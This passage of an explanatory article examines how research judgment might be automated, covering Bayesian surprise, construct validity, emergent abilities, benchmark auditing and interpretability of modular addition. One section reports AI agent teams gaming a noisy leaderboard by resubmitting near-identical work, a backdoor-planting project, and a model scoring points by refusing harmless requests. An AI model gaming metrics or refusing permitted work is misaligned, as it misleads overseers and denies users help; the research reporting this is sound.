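Before publication, the team asked researchers who did not know the findings to judge a long list of possible results that included the real ones. According to Evans, these researchers found the real results highly surprising. After publication, some people called the result obvious. Without a record of earlier judgments, it is hard to tell whether people expected a result or only think afterward that they did.

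Grokking appeared in accuracy, which the team already tracked, so an automatic alert for late jumps could catch another case if training ran long enough. To find emergent misalignment, the researchers had to think of new questions and keep asking after the first one revealed nothing. People seldom report anomalies they wrongly dismissed, so we can learn little from these two successes about how reliably researchers notice anomalies.

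### Searching for surprise

Some systems try to automate the noticing by measuring how much a result changes a model's beliefs. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each possible explanation before an experiment (the prior) and revises it afterward (the posterior). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

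Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the prior probability of explanation *i* and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is its posterior probability. The surprise is zero if no belief changes. If there are two possible explanations, a result that raises the probability of one from 1% to 99% has a surprise of about 4.5 nats, while a result that raises it from 50% to 99% has a surprise of about 0.6 nats.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to let a system choose its own hypotheses about a dataset. The system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true and estimates the model's prior belief from the answers. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the results and asks again. A result counts as surprising if the model's average belief crosses 0.5. For example, if the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once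 out of ten after it, the estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The second estimate is not lower because it pools the answers from both rounds.

AutoDiscovery chooses what to test next using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. Each hypothesis is a branch that can lead to further hypotheses. The system tests more hypotheses on branches that have produced surprises, but also returns to branches it has explored less. With a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods across 21 datasets in fields such as biology and economics.

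People with graduate training in science or engineering also found 67% of these results surprising. The figure was 11% when Agarwal and colleagues instead rewarded the search for finding results that the model labeled surprising. Measuring a change in belief therefore worked much better than using the model's labels. But people rated the results as about equally interesting and useful whichever reward the search had used.

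The prior also has to be updated as the search produces results. AutoDiscovery always compared a result with the model's prior from before the search began, even if earlier results had already implied it. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) gave the model up to 25 related earlier results before asking for its prior. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, for a net drop of about 37.5%.

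Correcting the reward improved the search only when Agarwal and colleagues also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier results had largely settled and favor those unlike anything it had tested. With all three changes, it found an average of 31% more results that remained surprising.

Another approach is to compare observations with the published literature. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) describes SciLink, a materials science system that turns all the observations in a microscope image or spectrum into claims, including observations unrelated to the original question. It searches for earlier work on each claim and scores the claim's novelty from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (groundbreaking). A system like this might have flagged the alignment rating of 40, which was also incidental to the planned experiment. The published examples demonstrate how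 SciLink works and do not report new discoveries. Observations from a faulty instrument could also score as novel, because nobody would have published them.

### Why surprise is not enough

An observation can be very surprising and still probably be a mistake. Suppose that before an experiment there is a 5% chance that the code contains a serious bug, a 0.1% chance that the experiment will reveal a new effect, and a 94.9% chance of neither. An odd result then appears. It would occur 30% of the time with a bug, 50% with a new effect, and 0.1% with neither.

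Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the odd result under that explanation, then divides by the total:

$$P(\text{new effect}\mid\text{odd result}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.949 \times 0.001} \approx 0.03$$

Now suppose someone reimplements the experiment without having seen the original code and gets the same result. This would happen 90% of the time if the effect were real, but only 1% of the time if the first result came from a bug, because two people rarely make the same mistake. If there were neither a real effect nor a bug, it would again happen 0.1% of the time.

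| Explanation | Before the experiment | After the odd result | After the reimplementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 5% | 91% | 25% |
| New effect | 0.1% | 3% | 75% |
| Neither | 94.9% | 6% | 0.2% |

The odd result makes a new effect about thirty times as likely as before, but a bug is still thirty times as likely as a new effect. The amount of surprise does not distinguish them. The odd result has a surprise of 2.6 nats, nearly all of it from the increased probability of a bug, while the successful reimplementation has a surprise of 2.1 nats. A system that searched for the largest surprise would therefore rank the odd result, which is probably a bug, above the reimplemented result, which is probably a new effect.

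Running the same code again would hardly help, since most bugs would produce the same result twice. If bugs and real effects each repeated 95% of the time, the probability of a new effect would stay at about 3%.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the prior for a new effect were 1% instead of 0.1%, its probability would be 24% after the odd result and 97% after the reimplementation. A researcher has to know how often this kind of code fails and what results known effects could produce to choose sensible numbers. Much of the judgment in responding to an anomaly goes into making these estimates.

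How much evidence is enough also depends on the cost of being wrong. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, argue that a false principle misleads every later experiment, whereas waiting to accept a true one only costs time. In their model, an agent should accept a new effect only if its probability exceeds

$$\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

where *c*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of accepting a false effect and *c*<sub>missed</sub> is the cost of failing to accept a real one. If the first cost is nine times the second, the threshold is 90%, and the 75% in the example would call for another test.

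### How agents handle odd results

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents would question false results planted in simulated research projects, which were based on 30 neuroscience papers. An agent proposed what to study, received a result, and then chose whether to repeat the study, explore something else or draw a conclusion. With a set probability, the agent received a plausible result that contradicted the paper. Cui counted this false result as detected if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

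When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether they were scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. During a project, the detection rate could be even lower. The agents still had some sensitivity to false results, asking for repeats much more often after them than after true ones. Cui suggests that keeping track of a long project leaves a model with less attention for doubting the latest result.

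However, the two rates are not directly comparable. In isolation, a model only had to judge the statement, but during a project it could judge a result doubtful and still move on. An agent that seldom asks for repeats will detect few false results, however well it can tell them from true ones. Plausible false results are also hard for people to detect, so without neuroscientists' scores on the same results, it is unclear how badly the models did.

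Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents use evidence more generally. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, including chemical analysis, electrical circuits and machine learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled the steps in the agents' records, such as proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and linked those that depended on one another.

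In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. It never updated a belief in 71%, and it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. Agents tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7% of records.

The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's beliefs, so it does not mean that agents ignored three quarters of refutations. The 68% includes tasks with a well-defined procedure, where an agent has less need to reconsider its beliefs. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of records for those tasks, but they still did so in 60% of records for tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses.

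Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of a successful run. On procedural tasks, such as the machine learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to improve performance. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole record, so a poor start does not fully explain their difficulty with those tasks.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Cui's included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Ríos-García and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Most of the tasks came from sciences other than deep learning. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about how a current leading model would treat an anomaly in a training run.

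Some newer models make similar errors. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues analyzed 243 attempts by Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to discover altered laws of physics through simulated experiments. In 15.7% of the attempts, the agent recognized that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise its belief. In 25.1%, it made claims that its own data did not support. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which agents instead changed direction without enough follow-up.

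Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is a small model, and stronger models may do better. But on TasteVal, even Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked how much its results varied between random seeds, and an agent that doesn't know how much results normally vary can't tell which ones are surprising.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

One remedy is to make agents write down what they believe and why. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes an agent with a registry in which each hypothesis has a probability. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below.

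In a run on crystal structures, the agent gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 50%, then lowered it to 14% after testing. It refined the idea and gave the new version 58%, but lowered that to 18% after seeing further evidence. The agent then turned to a different explanation, which became part of its final answer.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with an ordinary planning agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for both. Over three runs, 83% of the planning agent's steps were tests and none were explicit belief updates. The planning agent had no registry in which to record such updates, so their absence does not show that it ignored its results. The comparison also does not show that the registry led to more accurate conclusions. The registry's clearest benefit is that a person can check which evidence changed each belief.

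Such a check can reveal possible problems. For example, every hypothesis that began with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have chosen these hypotheses well or tested them too leniently.

Yu and colleagues developed a more active version called EpiCompass. Its hypotheses are formulas that a program can run, so EpiCompass can compare each one with all the data collected so far and label each experiment as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent uses these labels to update its probabilities. When it needs a new idea, it looks at the unresolved conflicts, proposes four hypotheses and chooses one. Before its final submission, it reviews the whole record.

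With EpiCompass, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite kept a belief despite recognized conflicts in 9.5% of attempts (about 23), down from 15.7% (about 38). It found the correct physical law in 60.9% of cases, compared with 46.6% for the simpler agent. The newer Gemini-3.7-Flash improved from 37.7% to 53.0%.

Belief tracking explains only part of the improvement. Proposing several hypotheses and reviewing the answer also helped. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates but kept the other components, Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.7% on physical laws and from 79.0% to 67.9% on a chemistry benchmark.

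This approach would be harder to apply to many findings in deep learning. A physical formula predicts a number for every experiment, but a hypothesis such as "this attention head matches rhymes" does not. Someone has to decide what the head should do in each case before a program can flag observations that conflict with the hypothesis.

### Separating bad data from new effects

A belief record does not help if the evidence in it is wrong. Li, Pu and colleagues designed TRIAGE-PIEVO to keep unreliable anomalies from changing an agent's principles. The system predicts each result and computes an anomaly score,

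$$s = \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\sigma}$$

where *y* is the result, *ŷ* is the prediction and *σ* is the uncertainty of the prediction. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the system sets the result aside and starts checking it.

The system first repeats the measurement with the same evaluator, which can rule out random noise. Results that agree can guide the search for new experiments but cannot yet change a principle. The system then uses a different evaluator to check the first for faults. It accepts a new principle only after independent tests on cases that were not used to propose it. If later tests contradict the principle, the system withdraws it, along with any principles derived from it.

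Li and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, including designing molecules and superconductors. Its rate of false revisions was 4.8%. The rate rose to 34.5% without tests on new cases, and to 45.8% when a repeat from the same source counted as independent evidence. As in the worked example, repeating a measurement does little to confirm a result if the repeat has the same fault. The full system still recognized 92.4% of the real mechanisms, although weak effects could fall below its threshold.

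Checking also uses resources and can hinder a search. In a smaller experiment, the system with checks but without the improved search method scored 60.6%, below the original system's 64.8%. With both, it scored 66.0%.

In deep learning, a researcher could make similar checks with another random seed, a second implementation, and then a different model or dataset. The grokking team, for example, tried other tasks and networks. An agent can run these checks once it has flagged an anomaly, and they take little time for small experiments. But TRIAGE-PIEVO can flag a result only if it has a prediction to compare it with. It would have had no anomaly score for the model that rated its own alignment at 40 unless someone had already thought to predict that rating.

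## Judging whether a measurement captures the concept

A result can hold up under every new seed and reimplementation and still be evidence about something other than the concept researchers meant to measure. In Anthropic's work on ten alignment failures, one model gained points partly by refusing harmless requests. The program computed its score correctly, but it would have been a mistake to treat that score as a measure of safety.

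Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The standard account comes from psychology, where researchers had built many tests for traits that can't be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what evidence could justify saying that such a test measures anxiety or intelligence. Neural network researchers now have the same problem when they try to measure deception, reasoning and in-context learning.

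### A network of predictions

In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it matters that the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

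The two explanations make different predictions about other measurements. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should rise with scores on an established anxiety scale and with how tense other students find the person, and in the example they do, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.45 respectively. If the test measured ambition, its scores should also vary with social class and career goals, but they hardly do.

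Cronbach and Meehl called a web of such predictions a nomological network. It links concepts to one another and to things people can observe. Each prediction that comes true is a reason to keep the interpretation, but none proves it. They wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" When a prediction fails, the test, the other measurement or the theory of anxiety may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

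People cannot validate a test of a concept together if they mean different things by it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist for whom aggressiveness means open attacks on others, and another who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Researchers could easily disagree in the same way about deception in language models, for instance about whether a model deceives when it leaves out an inconvenient fact.

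Definitions affect even the arithmetic. Suppose a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with performance on a puzzle that calls for creativity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the variation in the test comes from something else. The puzzle suggests that at least 36% comes from creativity:

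$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \;\le\; \text{share due to creativity} \;\le\; 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

The lower limit is tentative, because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity. The upper limit depends on how creativity is defined. Someone who thinks that creative people draw on what they know would see no problem with the correlation of 0.40. A program can compute both limits, but only after someone has defined creativity.

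Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should draw up a nomological network before they build a benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from a theory of human abilities that connects reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or planning several steps ahead, and to neighboring abilities such as working memory. A benchmark with only sequence tasks would then cover just part of reasoning. He acknowledges that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people.

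The psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter account requires that the measured attribute exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, and because research on networks' internals has mostly explained narrow behaviors. For those behaviors, though, researchers can sometimes come close to meeting the standard. They can remove an induction head and see whether in-context learning declines, a kind of experiment that psychologists cannot run on a person's anxiety.

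### Which checks a program can run

In practice, the judgment divides into four checks. The table applies them to an imaginary test of deception in language models.

| Check | Question about the deception test | What a program can do | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it include misleading omissions as well as false statements? | Count the test items of each kind | Which kinds count as deception |
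| Rival explanations | Do models score high because they do not know the answers? | Ask the same questions without any incentive to lie | Which rival explanations to test |
| Agreement with other measures | Do its scores rise with another deception test but not with a vocabulary test? | Compute the correlations | Which measures ought to agree |
| Prediction elsewhere | Do models with high scores deceive people in new settings? | Run the models there and compare | What deception would look like there |

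The induction score has a small gap because it compares tokens and so misses a head that matches rhymes. In Anthropic's deception results, the method that won on the benchmarks did no better in a separate audit than a mid-ranked method. Software produced both sets of numbers, but someone has to decide whether the benchmarks or the audit came closer to measuring deception.

The easiest check to automate is whether benchmarks meant to measure the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual starting point, a latent factor model, which treats scores on several benchmarks as partly the product of one hidden quantity. If benchmarks for mathematical reasoning measure the same thing, their scores should rise and fall together. But more capable models tend to do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can agree closely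 without measuring the same ability. Testing whether a benchmark's scores diverge from measures of other abilities is more informative, and it requires someone to decide which abilities are different.

Repeating a test with new random seeds checks only its reliability. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of the concept.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

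A dispute about large language models shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it.

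Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered another explanation, in which the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of getting all *n* tokens right is

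$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{\,n}$$

Consider four models of increasing size, each more accurate per token than the last by the same amount:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on a ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token improves steadily, but exact match stays near zero and then jumps from 0.11 to 0.60. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely get none exactly right, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked any ability at the task. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, addition scores rose gradually with model size.

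The formula shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that a metric produced any particular jump. In real answers, errors often occur together, as when a forgotten carry makes several digits of a sum wrong. Exact match is then higher than the formula implies for the same accuracy per token, and the jump is less steep.

There is also a good case for exact match. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs correct answers, a model that improves from 11% to 60% goes from nearly useless to often useful. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps become predictable once researchers measure something continuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they did not call metrics like exact match wrong.

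The two sides can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about emergence. If "emergent" means that a model becomes useful over a narrow range of sizes, exact match is a reasonable test. If it means that nobody could have predicted the change, accuracy per token is better evidence, and it counts against emergence here. A program can compute both metrics for any model, but it cannot determine which meaning a researcher intended.

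Some jumps also seem to survive a change of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear when a model's training loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly if the loss on each token does. Models trained to add still fell into two separate groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. If the random seed affects which group a model falls into, a researcher who trains one model of each size could mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a threshold in size.

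*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks to make before claiming that an ability is emergent, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A script could run most of these once someone has chosen the continuous score. The jump that led to induction heads passes the first check because Olsson and colleagues measured it as a difference in loss.

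### How often benchmark designers make the case

Researchers often publish a benchmark without arguing that it measures what they say it does. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most (81.3%) used exact match for at least part of their scoring, so the question about sudden jumps could arise for them.

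These figures describe what authors reported, not how often they were wrong. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, and the evidence a paper offers for validity can be weak. The reviewers' judgments also varied, with agreement averaging 0.52 on 46 papers that two people reviewed (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

To show what a better case would look like, Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Its designers gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not look like failures of reasoning. They also noted that the problems require reading comprehension, but did not measure how much of the difficulty came from it. Models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as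 a measure of grade-school math, but are more cautious about using it as a measure of logical reasoning.

Safety is harder to define than math. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that people had already identified. Of the 210, 68% tested the model in a single exchange, although many harms develop over a long conversation. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

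Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% mainly reported how often models passed or failed. By that measure, a model that insults users in 5% of tests is as safe as one that explains how to build a weapon in 5%. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues describe safety scores as a proxy for a proxy. Designers turn an idea such as harm into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number, and meaning can be lost at both steps. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, harm to users has not necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the two are related. A benchmark for known risks is still useful for assessing those risks, but it is a mistake to read a good score as a sign that a model is safe in general.

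### What agents do with an imperfect metric

When a metric does not quite match the goal, a research agent has to choose which to pursue. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* (Arcadia Impact, 2026) describes three projects in which teams of four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions to a leaderboard, which ranked them on a test hidden from the agents.

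In the first project, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as a color that goes with an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in the missing items when given only part of a bundle. The score rose steadily. One agent concluded that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of its solution to try for a lucky score. The supervising researcher, who knew the task well, missed this and reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Arcadia Impact does not think the repeated submissions spoiled the project.

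The second project was the most successful, even though its metric was useless. The agents had to plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then built their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make backdoors survive random further training. A second team given the same task did much the same. Arcadia Impact suggests that because the agents could no longer raise the score, they were free to pursue what the researchers wanted.

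The backdoor project is encouraging evidence that agents can improve a measurement, and it fits TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.0 built its own tests when it could not see the score. But the project's goal was unusually clear. Everyone could agree that a backdoor that survives a stronger attack is more robust, so the agents did not have to decide what robustness meant.

In the third project, the agents had no such guide. They had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions through conversations with it, and write a blog post arguing that this is happening. Language models scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. When the researchers asked them to try something new, the agents made small edits and then went back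 to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact notes that telling the agents in advance what to conclude may have encouraged this.

The agents' evidence also had a validity problem. Both the original team and a second team on a different model looked up the share of code changes Claude had written in Inspect, a software framework for testing models, and used it as their main evidence. But a researcher can let Claude write code without adopting any of its opinions, so this share is weak evidence for the claim.

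People found these runs hard to judge from the logs because the agents' language became steadily more obscure. One agent described its result as a point that "completes the keying x meta 2x2". Arcadia Impact learned more by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what its goal was. A second model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behavior matched what the researchers wanted. In the third project, the researcher had written off the second team entirely, but these interviews turned up some real work, including data that one agent had collected from an online forum for alignment research. Human impressions were too harsh in this case, though they had been too favorable in another.

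An agent could lie in such an interview. Arcadia Impact chose the three projects as illustrations, so they show that these failures happen, but not how often.

### Models as auditors

Language models are already useful for finding faults in benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. This revealed 12 defects that the designers later confirmed in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject-matter experts had helped to validate. One task asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but its grading script checked for the drugs' ordinary names, so a correct answer would fail.

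Experts had separately reviewed 50 biology tasks and revised 17 of them, fixing 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of those problems, and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. People still had to decide which of the other problems the models reported were real.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agents reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in math (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading more often relies on detailed criteria or another model's judgment.

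When people checked 56 of the major problems by hand, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. In another test, an audit using Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of a benchmark for command-line tasks had independently fixed. Removing the tasks with reported problems changed how models ranked.

Nearly all of these defects are inconsistencies that an auditor can find by comparing one part of a task with another, without asking whether the task measures scientific ability or safety well. Wang and colleagues also left out benchmarks with subjective grading, where people are most likely to disagree about the concept.

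Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the harder judgment in *Tampered ML*. They took experiments from prominent machine learning papers and had a model change a small detail in each, typically about 2% of the text, so that the experiment no longer supported its claim. One of the eight kinds of flaw was a measurement that did not match the claim, even if the program computed it correctly. Models saw the original and altered plans and had to pick the sounder one. They got credit only if they chose correctly with the plans shown in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

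Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. That probably understates its ability to find ordinary flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for several models. Also, people who checked a sample estimated that about 14% of the pairs had no clear flaw, so some of the answers counted as errors may not have been wrong.

However, real plans do not come with a corrected version beside them. When models rated each plan separately, Opus 5 rated the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ebadian and colleagues consider separate rating closer to how people would use such a reviewer. The result fits *SoundnessBench*, where models approved too many weak plans.

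The models often identified the relevant detail but misjudged its importance. Some favored a flawed plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. One model identified that a plan leaked information it should not have used, but still favored it because disclosing the leak was "preferable to an unspecified procedure". Almost half of benchmarks are published without evidence that they are valid, so common practice is a poor guide to validity.

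Two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did substantially better on difficult pairs when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers also told them the kind of flaw. So the models could apply the right principle once they knew which one mattered, but someone reviewing a new experiment also has to decide which one matters.

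## Explaining a newly found mechanism

Researchers usually explain a network's behavior by first locating the components that matter for it, then working out what those components compute. Programs now do much of the first step, but people still do most of the second.

### Locating components

The standard way to locate a mechanism's components is activation patching. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a version with other names, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and sees whether the answer changes. A program can repeat this for every component and connection and discard those that don't affect the answer. Success can be measured numerically, so the task is verifiable, and algorithms have done it since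 2023.

The result is a list of entries such as "layer 9, head 9". Changing any of the listed heads affects the answer, but the heads do different jobs. According to the published explanation of this circuit, some heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while others keep the model from attending to "John", the repeated name. To tell these jobs apart, someone has to think of both and design an experiment in which they lead to different results. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as still largely manual.

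### Addition as rotation

One of the most thoroughly explained networks is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the possible pairs in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network showed grokking, the late generalization that OpenAI researchers had discovered by accident. Nanda then worked out from the weights how the network computed its answers.

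The network places the numbers around a circle. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa* and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The network then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

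A clock face is a small example. It has 12 numbers, so each hour is 30°. To find the time three hours after 10 o'clock, turn 10 into 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 into 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The identities give

$$\cos = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87, \qquad \sin = -0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. On the clock face, the hours next to the right answer score 0.87. With 113 numbers and a frequency of 1, the neighbors would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbors about −2.

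None of this is visible in a table of weights. The explanation began when Tom Lieberum, one of the paper's authors, noticed that the network's internal values rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, then showed that the network represented its inputs almost entirely with six frequencies. A computer can do a Fourier transform instantly, but someone has to suspect that it is the right thing to compute.

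Someone also had to recognize the result. In one part of the network, Nanda and colleagues found two large terms at frequency 14: the product of the two inputs' cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of their sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. A reader who remembers the first identity will see that the two terms add up to roughly 44 times the cosine of a sum.

If the explanation was right, only the five frequencies should matter, so the researchers tested it by altering the network. Removing any one of the five from the network's output greatly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (simple units that each output one number) with formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%.

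The work took "significant amounts of manual effort", according to the paper. In *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda calls the algorithm unexpected and says some details of even this small model remain unclear.

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. They found that the circuit formed gradually while the test loss was still flat. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorized answers. A script can now repeat this kind of analysis on other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied similar Fourier methods to an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures, and the trigonometric explanation fit well.

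### A rival algorithm for the same task

An explanation that fits one network may not fit another trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some of them used a different algorithm from the one Nanda had found. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the other one the Pizza.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues fixed the attention in some of their networks so that every position got equal weight. These networks could only average the two inputs before passing the result on.

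Averaging the two positions can also work. On the clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by checking which thin slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate *c* reflect this difference:

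$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

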